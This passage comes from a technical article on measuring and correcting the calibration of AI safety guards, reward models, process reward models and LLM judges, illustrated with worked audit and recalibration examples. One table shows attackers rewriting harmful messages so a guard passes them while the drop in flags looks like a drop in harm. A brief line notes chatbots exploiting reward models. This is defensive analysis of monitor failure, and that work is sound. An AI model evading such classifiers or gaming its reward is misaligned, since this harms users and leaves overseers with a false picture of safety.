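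Error rates published by Liu and colleagues vary even more. On four sets of chatbot replies, Llama Guard 3's false-alarm rate ranged from 3.5% to 35.3% and its miss rate from 3.7% to 46.0%. At a prevalence of 5%, those rates imply a precision of 49% on one set and 13% on another. Some of the variation comes from different labelling policies, but an operator's policy will also differ from the benchmark's.

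Two checks can rule out label shift, meaning a pure change in prevalence. Label shift doesn't change how well a guard ranks harmful cases above benign ones, so if the guard ranks them better or worse in a labelled live sample than on the benchmark, Tasche's formula doesn't apply. The second check needs no live labels, because under label shift the distribution of live scores must be a mixture of the benchmark's harmful and benign distributions. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, 20% of harmful messages and 9% of benign ones scored 0.30. A change in prevalence alone can't explain 30% of live messages scoring 0.30, since any mixture would give a share between 9% and 20%.

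New attacks are the most worrying case. Suppose attackers in that example learn to rewrite half of the harmful messages the guard used to flag, so that these score 0.02. The table compares the result with a drop in prevalence that would give the same precision.

| Situation | Prevalence | Flags | Precision | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original traffic | 10% | 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.049 |
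| After the new attack | 10% | 720 | 0.39 | 0.078 |
| Fewer harmful messages, no new attack | 5.3% | 758 | 0.39 | 0.025 |

This attack makes the guard pass 720 harmful messages instead of 440, but someone who sees only the flags would probably conclude that harmful traffic had nearly halved. The formula for estimating prevalence gives a similarly mistaken estimate of 4.5%. A change in prevalence moves precision and the false omission rate in the same direction, whereas this attack lowers precision and raises the false omission rate. The operator has to label some passed messages to tell the two apart.

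Automatic alarms can help to decide when to recheck a classifier's calibration. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a method that monitors the inputs to four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, for changes. The method detected 91.5% of the changes and raised an alarm in 5.6% of the streams where nothing had changed. But an alarm doesn't show whether the inputs that a classifier passes are now more likely to be harmful.

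### Checking only the flags

Moderators usually review what a guard flags, and users appeal when it blocks their messages, but nobody reviews most of what it passes. An operator can use the resulting labels to measure precision but not the false omission rate, however many it collects.

Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medical statisticians have long known it as verification bias. If doctors order a definitive test only for patients who already look ill, no one can tell from the records how many of the others have the disease. Similarly, Wróbel and colleagues couldn't calculate recall because they could afford to annotate only texts that at least one of their classifiers had flagged. Their own model had high precision, but it may still have missed many texts it should have flagged.

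User reports fill only part of the gap. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that user reports at Pinterest correlate only weakly with how much violating content people see. Some users don't report harmful content because they were looking for it.

The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't clearly require companies to check the content their classifiers pass. It tells platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that this wording lets companies pick the most flattering measure, and that regulators should read it to mean precision and recall. Recall is much more expensive to estimate because it requires searching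 the passed content for rare harmful cases.

### Auditing the passes

The simplest remedy is to label a random sample of passes. The precision of the result depends on the number of labels. For a share $h$ and $n$ labelled cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}}$$

With 100 labelled flags and a precision of 0.56, the margin of error is about 0.10, so the true precision could be between 0.46 and 0.66. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, or 400.

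The formula does not work when an audit finds no harmful cases. If the false omission rate (the harm rate among passes) is $h$, the chance of finding none in $n$ passes is $(1-h)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on $h$ of about $3/n$. If an audit of 3,000 passes finds nothing harmful, the false omission rate is therefore at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

This 0.1% limit still allows many missed messages and leaves recall uncertain. If a guard passes a million messages a day, up to 1,000 of them could be harmful. If it also flags 560 harmful messages a day, its recall could be anywhere from 36% to 100%.

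Stratified sampling can find more of the harmful messages a guard misses, with the same number of labels, by sampling some groups of passed messages more heavily. Suppose a guard passes 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The 1,000 messages with scores just below the threshold include 80 of the harmful ones, and the other 99,000 include 20. A simple random audit of 3,000 passed messages would find about 3 harmful ones. An audit that takes 500 from the group near the threshold and 2,500 from the rest would find about 40.

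Dividing those 40 by 3,000 would overstate the harmful rate, because the sample overrepresents high-scoring passes. The correct estimate weights each message by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a message from the small group counts as 2 passes and one from the large group counts as about 40. On average, this gives 80 + 20 = 100 harmful messages, the correct total. The standard error is about half that of the simple audit, which would need more than three times as many labels to match it.

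Labeling 2,500 messages from the large group will usually turn up one harmful message or none, but an audit that skipped the group would miss a fifth of the harm, as well as any new attack that gets very low scores.

Large platforms use a more flexible version of this method. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, describes one at YouTube. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues draw a new sample every day, giving each item $j$ a weight of

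$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

Here $C_j$ is the number of times users saw the item, $s_j$ is its risk score, and the small constant $\epsilon$ gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection. The exponents control how strongly views and risk affect the sample. The risk score affects only an item's chance of being labelled, and dividing by that probability removes the score's influence from the estimate. If the score gets worse at finding violations, the margin of error typically widens, but the estimate stays unbiased.

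When weights are uneven, a few heavily weighted items can dominate the result. Dobi and colleagues track this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. They choose settings that find as many violations as possible while keeping the effective sample size above a minimum. They also break down one daily sample by country, age of content and other segments. A guard's operator could treat "flag" and "pass" as two such segments and get precision and the false omission rate from the same audit.

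Small audits can also test whether an old calibration still holds. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, did this for a language model that grades chatbot answers. They labelled a small sample of answers from each new chatbot and checked whether the average difference between the label and the calibrated score was zero. The calibration held for three chatbots but failed for one instructed to be unhelpful, where the average difference was −0.31.

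For a guard, this test should be run separately on flags and passes, because opposite errors in the two groups can cancel in the overall average. In the attack example, flags have an average score of 0.78 but a precision of 0.39, while passes have an average score of 0.050 but 7.8% are harmful. Calibration still appears to improve when judged by the overall average, which the attack lowers from 0.126 to 0.103 while the prevalence remains 0.10.

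### Mistakes in the labels

Auditors make mistakes too, and the kind that matters differs between flags and passes. Let $r$ be the share of harmful cases that a labeller recognises and $f$ the share of benign cases that they wrongly call harmful. If the true harm rate is $h$, the measured rate is

$$rh + f(1-h)$$

Suppose a labeller recognises 90% of harmful cases and wrongly marks one benign case in a thousand as harmful. If the true precision of the flags is 0.56, the measured precision is 0.50, almost entirely because the labeller misses some harmful cases. If the true false omission rate of the passes is 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.19%, almost double, because about half of the passed cases that the labeller marks as harmful are really benign.

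Dobi and colleagues label items with a language model, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Because violations are rare, they tune the model's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms. They correct the measured prevalence when the model's false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of it. Before accepting a sudden rise in prevalence as real, they relabel the same items and send those that most affect the estimate to experts.

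### Bias in measured calibration error

Even with perfect labels, a small sample makes calibration look worse than it is, because ECE averages the absolute gaps in its bins, so random gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose an operator labels 100 flags and 900 passes from a perfectly calibrated guard and sorts each group into five equal-sized bins. If about 80% of the flags and 5% of the passes are harmful, the expected ECE is around 0.07 for the flags and 0.01 for the passes. The ECE is higher for the flags only because there are fewer of them and their outcomes vary more.

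The Brier score's reliability term has the same bias. In Siegert's simulations with 250 forecasts, noise raised it an average of 0.003 above its true value of 0.034, and raised resolution by about the same amount. Ferro and Fricker's correction estimates the noise in a bin of $n$ cases with harm rate $h$ as $h(1-h)/(n-1)$ and subtracts the average over bins from both terms. This cut the average error to about 0.001 for reliability and 0.0003 for resolution. The corrected terms can be negative when the true values are close to zero.

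Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate calibration error without bins. They fit a recalibration model on part of the labelled data and use it to predict whether each score in the rest is too high or too low. They take the score minus the outcome when the prediction is "too high" and the outcome minus the score when it is "too low", then average these differences. For instance, if messages scored 0.70 are harmful 40% of the time and the model correctly predicts "too high", the average is 0.30, the true gap. Wrong predictions lower the estimate on average, so V-ECE tends to underestimate the error.

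Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 two-class classifiers, using artificial labels so that they knew the true calibration error. Most methods that fitted and measured on the same data overestimated it in 69% to 98% of trials. Versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. The standard version typically recovered 84% of the true error but was no more accurate than an ordinary ECE with 15 equally filled bins. The classifiers used tabular data, not text, and each test had at least 915 cases, far more than an audit of 100 flags.

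V-ECE's more useful feature for guards is that it separates overconfidence from underconfidence. With a threshold of 0.5, averaging the same differences separately over flags and passes gives four numbers. For the original 10,000-message example, the true values are:

| Contribution to the overall ECE of 0.042 | Overconfident | Underconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 0.024 | 0 |
| Passes | 0.008 | 0.010 |

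The 0.024 comes from false alarms that the scores didn't predict. The 0.008 comes from the 8,000 passes scored 0.02, of which 3% are harmful. It is the smallest of the three errors, but the only one where the harmful share is higher than the score.

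## Does the split by predicted label make sense for reward models and automated judges?

The split makes sense when the two labels mean different things, as "flag" and "pass" do. Many reward models and automated judges instead compare two responses and predict which one people would prefer. Their labels are "first" and "second", which usually reflect only the order of the responses.

### From rewards to probabilities

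Most reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. The model gives each response a single number, its reward $r$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two rewards into a probability:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Rewards of 2.0 and 0.9 give a probability of 0.75 that the first response is preferred, and so do rewards of 102.0 and 100.9, because only the difference matters. You can't work out the probability that a response is good from its reward alone. The training data only compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt would fit the data equally well, and a response with a reward of 3 on one prompt may be worse than a response with a reward of 1 on another. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026)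 notes that this makes it hard to set a threshold for acceptable quality.

The arbitrary constant also makes a reward model's uncertainty harder to measure. A common method is to train several versions of the model and see how much their rewards differ. Two versions could agree on every comparison but differ by a constant, which would make the model look very uncertain. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty, prevents this by training each version to keep its rewards close to zero.

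Calibration therefore applies to the probability for a pair. Among pairs where the model gives response A a 75% chance of being preferred, people should prefer A 75% of the time. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change this probability, but doubling every reward raises it to 90% without changing the rankings.

### What happens when the responses swap places

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the difference, which turns a probability of $p$ into $1 - p$. Suppose a reward model gives the response it scores higher a probability of 0.8 in 100 pairs, and people prefer that response in 70 of them. If that response comes first, the predicted label is "first", and the first response has a predicted probability of 0.8 and an observed frequency of 0.7. If it comes second, the predicted label is "second", and the first response has a predicted probability of 0.2 and an observed frequency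 of 0.3. The gap is 10 percentage points in both cases.

*RewardUQ* evaluates every pair in both orders, which makes the ECE for "first" verdicts equal to the ECE for "second" verdicts. If each pair appears once, in random order, the two figures can differ only by chance. Both verdicts are overconfident or underconfident by the same amount, so opposite errors cannot cancel between them the way they did between flags and passes.

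Using both orders also avoids a misleading ECE when a preference data set stores the preferred response first, as many do. If an analyst bins only the probabilities of the preferred responses, the observed frequency is 100% in every bin. A perfectly calibrated model that is always 80% confident gives the preferred response a probability of 0.8 in 80% of pairs and 0.2 in the rest. The average is 0.68, so the model's ECE would appear to be 0.32 instead of 0. Test sets that contain only harmful prompts distort a guard's ECE in the same way.

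The symmetry is guaranteed only if the model scores each response separately. A language model acting as a judge usually reads both responses in one prompt, and their order can affect its verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reversed the order of the responses in LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction following. The small Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7%.

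For a judge like this, splitting by the position it picks is useful. Suppose the better response comes first in 500 of 1,000 pairs, and the judge picks it 90% of the time when it comes first but only 70% of the time when it comes second. The judge then answers "first" 600 times and is right 75% of the time, and answers "second" 400 times and is right 87.5% of the time. If its confidence is always 0.8, its overall calibration is perfect, but its "first" verdicts are overconfident and its "second" verdicts are underconfident.

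### Labels with a fixed meaning

Reward models can also be split usefully if the labels describe the responses. Length is an easy example, since one response in a pair is normally longer, whatever the order. Suppose a reward model is 80% confident in all its choices:

| Model prefers | Pairs | Confidence | Share where people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer response | 600 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| The shorter response | 400 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
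| All | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The ECE on confidence is zero, but the model overrates long responses. A chatbot trained on its rewards would probably learn to ramble. The same analysis works for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. A developer would particularly want to know how often the model is right when it confidently prefers the response another classifier marked unsafe.

Length is worth checking in judges too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* padded responses with fixed, innocuous text, and its measure of bias towards longer responses ranged from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

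### How well calibrated are preference models?

*RewardUQ* measures both the ECE of the predicted preferences and the calibration of their uncertainty ranges. If the two rewards in the first example are each uncertain by ±0.3, the difference between them lies between 0.5 and 1.7, and the preference probability lies between 0.62 and 0.85. The bound calibration error counts only the cases where the observed frequency falls outside such a range. Swapping the responses turns an upper bound into a lower one, so a single figure covers both bounds.

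The study trained reward models on about 62,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of pairs with known preferences. It measured calibration for models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, using four ways of estimating uncertainty. The ECE was below 0.1 and the bound calibration error below 0.01 in every case. The smaller models gave many probabilities near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident in their more certain predictions.

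These results are better than most of those for guards, but the researchers had already rejected any training settings that gave an ECE above 0.05 on validation data. A model can also lower its bound calibration error by giving wide ranges, and one that always gave a range from 0 to 1 would have an error of zero but be useless. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts how often the uncertainty ranges of the two rewards don't overlap, and how often the model is right when they don't.

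The ordinal reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* avoids the arbitrary constant by rating each response from 1 to 9. It rescales the probabilities that a language model gives to the nine digits, just as a guard's score rescales the probabilities of two label words. One version also learns from labels that rate responses as bad (1 to 3), normal (4 to 6) or good (7 to 9), so a rating of 8 means the same on every prompt.

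For the ECE, the researchers grouped the ratings into these three levels and compared them with labels checked by GPT-4o and people:

| Model | ECE on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B without reward training | 26.72% |
| Ordinal reward model | 10.62% |
| Ordinal reward model trained with quality labels | 5.18% |

The baseline is an ordinary language model, so the table doesn't show that ordinal rewards are better calibrated than Bradley-Terry rewards. Three quarters of the improvement came with the first round of reward training. The quality labels then halved the remaining error, but the model's accuracy at picking the preferred response in RewardBench pairs fell from 91.3% to 88.9%.

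This ECE could be split by predicted level because "good" and "bad" have fixed meanings, but the published figure pools all three levels. A model that filters training data needs to be right mainly when it predicts "good", and its calibration error on those predictions could be much larger than the overall ECE of 5.18%.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores an unfinished solution, such as the first four steps of a proof. Its score can be read as the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer, so "likely to succeed" and "likely to fail" are meaningful labels.

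*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurate these probabilities are. Six language models solved mathematics problems step by step. Each model then generated many continuations from each of its partial solutions, and the share that reached the correct answer gave an estimate of the true probability of success. The researchers compared this estimate with the score from a leading process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

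The scores were too high, especially on hard problems. On MATH500, which resembles the reward model's training data, the ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 depending on which language model wrote the solutions. On problems from the AIME, a difficult school competition, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.51.

To measure overestimates alone, Park and colleagues used the Positive Brier score. With $s_i$ for the score and $p_i$ for the estimated success rate, it is

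$$\text{Positive Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(s_i - p_i,\, 0)^2$$

Dividing this by the ordinary Brier score gives the share of the squared error that comes from overestimates. This share was 71% to 92% on MATH500 and 96% to 99% on the AIME problems.

If a system uses the scores to decide how many attempts to make, overestimates cause it to make too few. To have a 99% chance of at least one correct solution, it needs 21 attempts if each has a 20% chance of success, but 2 if each has a 90% chance. If the score is 90% but the true chance is 20%, the system will stop after two attempts and have a 36% chance of a correct solution. In the experiment, the original scores led the system to make about one attempt per problem. The smallest language model, Llama-3.2-1B, then solved 23% of MATH500, compared with 48% when it made 64 attempts per problem and the reward model chose the best.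 With recalibrated scores, it solved 46% using 64% of those attempts.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, identify one reason for the optimism. A partial solution has no single probability of success, because a strong language model is more likely to finish it correctly than a weak one. Write $q_{\text{train}}$ for the success rate of the model that produced the training data and $q_{\text{use}}$ for that of the model now solving the problem. The error in a score is then

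$$s - q_{\text{use}} = (s - q_{\text{train}}) + (q_{\text{train}} - q_{\text{use}})$$

The second bracket is positive whenever a weaker model writes the continuations, even if the reward model learned its training data perfectly. Qiao and colleagues found that a reward model's errors centred on zero for problems like those in its training data, but its scores were too high on average when a weaker language model wrote the continuations.

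Their remedy combines several reward estimates and gives more weight to the lower ones. Averaged over four benchmarks that combine images and text, it had these effects:

| | Standard model | Qiao and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.2090 | 0.1731 |
| Part from overestimates (Positive Brier) | 0.1945 | 0.1476 |
| Part from underestimates (the difference) | 0.0145 | 0.0255 |

Overestimates fell by 24%, but the error from underestimates rose by about three quarters. This is worthwhile if overestimation is the main problem, but the Positive Brier score alone would not show the increase in error from underestimates. A model that gave every solution a score of zero would have a perfect Positive Brier score.

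### Overestimates and "accept" verdicts

The Positive Brier score counts overestimates at every score, so it doesn't measure calibration on accepted solutions alone. Suppose a system accepts solutions that score at least 0.5. Half of the solutions score 0.9 and succeed 70% of the time, and the other half score 0.4 and succeed 10% of the time. The Positive Brier score is (0.2² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.065, and 69% of it comes from solutions that the system rejects. A calibration measure for accepted solutions would include only the gap between 0.9 and 0.7 here. In general, it would also count accepted solutions that succeed more often than their scores imply, which the Positive Brier score leaves out.

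The measure also means something different if an analyst replaces the estimated success rates with single outcomes. If $p_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, successes contribute nothing and each failure contributes $s_i^2$. The result is the Brier score for truly failed cases multiplied by their share of all cases. Like the true-label measures described earlier, it has the flaw that even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive score. Generating many continuations largely avoids this problem. With 16 continuations and a true success rate of 50%, random variation adds only about 0.008.

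### Are automated judges calibrated?

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 language models as judges on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of responses, one correct and one subtly wrong. They measured confidence in three ways: by asking the judge for a number, by repeating the question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up, and by reading the probability of the answer token. The table shows the ECE for six of the judges, in percentage points, with the accuracy from the first method.

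| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, repeated answers | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 47.4 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27% | 57.0 | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

Accuracies of 20% and 27% are strange for a choice between two responses, where guessing would give 50%. Judges probably got credit only if they picked the correct response in both orders, a rule that *VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) also uses for JudgeBench. A judge that guessed would then score 25%, and if it correctly reported 50% confidence in each choice, its ECE would be 25 points. Some of the overconfidence in the table may therefore come from comparing confidence in one answer with accuracy on two. The differences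 between judges are still large, and the weakest ones are the most overconfident.

No single way of measuring confidence is best for every judge. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that stated confidence was generally too high on JudgeBench, while confidence from repeated answers was too high for Llama models but too low for Qwen 32B. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), asking GPT-5 for the probability that one response was better than another gave an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that the token probabilities of three Qwen3.5 judges tended to be higher when the judges were wrong than when they were right.

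Newer judges also make confident mistakes. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 25% to 41% of its errors on preference questions, compared with 12% to 21% for JEV, a cheaper judge. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9 is wrong.

### Judges that pass or fail a response

A judge that marks single answers as correct or incorrect has labels with fixed meanings, like a guard. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that such judges tend to recognise most correct answers but also mark many incorrect ones as correct. These rates group answers by their true label, so the reliability of each verdict also depends on what share of the answers are correct, as it does for guards.

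Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct answers but also 50% of incorrect ones. The table shows how reliable its verdicts are for a weak and a strong chatbot.

| Share of answers that are correct | "Pass" verdicts that are right | "Fail" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 91% |
| 90% | 94% | 53% |

The weak chatbot's passes need checking, while nearly half of the strong chatbot's fails are the judge's mistakes, even though the judge is lenient. Lee and colleagues show that the share of answers that pass tends to overstate the quality of poor chatbots and understate that of very good ones. This judge would pass 72.5% of the weak chatbot's answers, although only 50% are correct.

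Published calibration figures for judges rarely separate passes from fails. The closest work is by Xu and colleagues, who estimate a judge's reliability separately for each verdict. They record the judge's internal activations just before it answers. For each verdict, they average the activations for correct judgments and subtract the average for incorrect ones. The result is a direction in activation space, and a new judgment scores higher the more closely its activations align with the direction for its verdict. A separate calibration map for each verdict then converts the score into the probability that the judgment is correct.

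The reason for the separation is similar to the reason for splitting calibration. If a judge is right more often when it answers "critical" than when it answers "non-critical", a direction based on all its judgments will partly separate the two answers rather than right from wrong judgments. Xu and colleagues tested their scores with two sizes of Qwen3 on a human preference benchmark and on a private auditing task that uses those two labels. In all four combinations of model and task, the scores ranked correct judgments above incorrect ones better than stated confidence or token probabilities did, but this doesn't show whether the scores are calibrated.

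### Why selection favours overestimates

Developers often generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-$n$. The chosen response is more likely than the others to have a score that is too high, so errors at the top of the scale matter far more than you would expect from the average ECE.

Suppose a model scores 90% of responses at 0.5, and half of these are good, as they should be. It scores the other 10% at 0.9, but only 60% of them are good. The ECE is just 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent responses scores 0.9 is $1 - 0.9^n$, which gives these results:

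| Responses generated | Average score of the chosen response | Chance that it is good | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| 64 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

With 16 responses, the gap is eight times the ECE. Choosing the highest-scored response is still sensible, because responses scored 0.9 are better than the others. As Park and colleagues point out, best-of-$n$ needs only the right order, so recalibration that preserves the order would correct the estimate of quality without changing which response is chosen.

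Picking the highest-scoring response works badly if the highest scores go to bad responses, for example because a chatbot has learned to exploit the reward model. If only 30% of the responses scored 0.9 were good, the ECE would still be low, at 0.06. But picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses, instead of generating just one, would lower the chance of a good result from 48% to 34%.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the gap when scores are the true quality plus random noise. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_n$ the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's score is then too high by

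$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_n$$

on average. If half of the variance is noise, the best of 4 responses is overrated by about 0.5 standard deviations and the best of 16 by about 0.9. The gap keeps growing, but slowly, because $\kappa_n$ is at most $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-$n$.

These noisy scores are right on average for responses of any given quality, but they aren't calibrated. High-scoring responses have a lower true quality, on average, than their scores indicate. Here, multiplying each score's distance from the mean by $h^2$ makes the scores calibrated and removes the winner's expected overestimate. In general, calibrated scores have no such bias after selection if the other responses' scores provide no further information about the winner.

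*From Curiosity to Caution* proposes more pessimistic scores as a remedy. Experiments by Qiao and colleagues suggest that pessimism helps a little. When they removed the step that gives more weight to low estimates, accuracy with the best of 16 responses dropped by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points on their four benchmarks.

Calibration over many prompts doesn't guarantee good choices within each one. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. About three quarters of the variance in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing a response. Picking the highest-scoring response gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. A judge could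 similarly have a low ECE because its scores reflect how easy each prompt is, and still be poor at distinguishing between responses to the same prompt.

A threshold selects for overestimates even when there is only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a change that makes a system one point worse, measured with random error that has a standard deviation of one point. The measurement is right on average, but in the 16% of cases where the change looks like an improvement and a developer would accept it, the measurement is too high by an average of 1.53 points. For the same reason, random noise in a guard's harm scores tends to make its flags overconfident and the content it passes look safer than it is.

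## Can recalibration correct flags and passes separately?

Yes, but temperature scaling, the most common method, can't. It moves the scores of flags and passes in opposite directions by matching amounts, so it helps only if both are overconfident or both are underconfident. More flexible methods can correct each separately, given enough labelled examples of both.

All the methods below, except the last one, work on a guard that has already been trained. An analyst takes labelled cases that the guard wasn't trained on, fits a function that turns the original harm score into a better calibrated one, and applies that function to new cases.

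### One temperature

The methods are easiest to compare on the log-odds scale, where a harm score $s$ becomes

$$z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so with a threshold of 0.5, flags have positive log-odds and passes have negative log-odds. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds $z$ of every score by one number $T$. A temperature above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. Analysts usually choose the $T$ that gives the lowest average logarithmic penalty on the labelled cases.

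Suppose a guard's flags all score 0.9 and 75% of them are harmful, while its passes all score 0.1 and 4% of them are harmful. Both scores are too high, so the flags are overconfident and the passes are underconfident.

| Temperature | Score of flags (75% harmful) | Score of passes (4% harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

A temperature of 2 corrects the flags but makes the passes look six times as dangerous as they are, while 0.69 corrects the passes but makes the flags even more overconfident.

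Sometimes the best compromise is a temperature of 1, which leaves every score unchanged. In the 1,000-message example from the first section, only 40% of flags with a score of 0.9 were harmful, but the guard's average confidence and accuracy were both 0.90. The best-fitting temperature is exactly 1, so the 50-point error among the flags remains.

Temperature scaling also cannot correct for a fall in prevalence, because that correction requires multiplying the odds by a constant, or equivalently adding a constant to the log-odds.

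### Adding a shift, a bend or steps

Platt scaling adds the missing constant:

$$z' = az + b$$

A negative $b$ lowers every harm score, which makes flags less confident and passes more confident. In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, setting $a = 0.97$ and $b = -1.04$ corrects both the flags and the passes exactly.

Some descriptions, including the one in *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), apply the formula to the raw score instead of its log-odds. If the raw score is already a probability, this version can't leave good scores alone. *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) mentions this as an advantage of beta calibration, which can. Beta calibration has three parameters:

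$$z' = a\ln s - b\ln(1-s) + c$$

If $a = b$, this is Platt scaling, and if $c$ is also zero, it is temperature scaling, as *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) points out. For scores near 0, $\ln(1-s)$ is almost zero, so the recalibrated score depends mostly on $a$, while for scores near 1 it depends mostly on $b$. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) shows that the result on the log-odds scale is roughly two straight lines that meet at a score of 0.5. Beta calibration therefore comes close to giving passes and flags separate temperatures, plus a shared shift.

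However, the bend always stays at 0.5. The 2022 paper includes a case where the true curve bends elsewhere and beta calibration can't fit it. The same could happen with the prompt-injection detectors described earlier, whose thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028. With thresholds that low, most of the range below 0.5 is flagged, and the same line covers both these flags and the passes.

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function that best fits the data, without assuming a particular formula. If 50% of cases scored 0.6 are harmful but only 40% of those scored 0.7 are, it gives both groups the same score. This assumes that the guard already ranks cases well. Histogram binning, which doesn't need this assumption, sorts cases into bins by score and replaces each score with the share of harmful cases in its bin.

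The table shows what each method does to the earlier example of 10,000 messages with four scores. "Flags" are the messages that the guard originally flagged.

| Method | 0.02 becomes | 0.30 becomes | 0.70 becomes | 0.95 becomes | ECE, flags | ECE, passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.020 |
| One temperature (1.18) | 0.036 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.019 |
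| Two temperatures (3.0 for flags, 1.08 for passes) | 0.027 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.015 |
| Platt scaling | 0.029 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Beta calibration | 0.030 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Isotonic regression or binning | 0.030 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

A single temperature barely reduces the error on flags, and it moves the score of 0.30 further from the true rate of 0.20. Two temperatures, one for flags and one for passes, do better, but they can't bring 0.70 down to 0.40 because a temperature never moves a score across 0.5. Platt scaling also has two parameters, and it removes most of the error because three of the four scores are too high and a shift lowers them all.

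The last row is perfect only because the example has four scores and thousands of labels. With fewer labels, isotonic regression and binning partly fit the noise. They also give many cases identical scores, which discards some of the guard's ranking.

Corrected scores need a new threshold. The 600 messages that scored 0.70 now score about 0.40, so software that still flags at 0.5 would pass them all, including 240 harmful ones. Keeping the original verdicts after Platt scaling requires lowering the threshold to 0.30, the corrected value of 0.5.

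### A calibrator for each verdict

Panchenko and colleagues propose a direct way to treat the predicted classes separately:

1. Divide the labelled cases by the class that the model predicted.
2. Fit one calibrator to each group.
3. Correct each new case with the calibrator for its predicted class.

Any of the methods above can serve as the calibrator. The argument for recalibrating each predicted class separately is that a neural network may be more overconfident about one class than another, and a method such as temperature scaling has to treat all classes alike.

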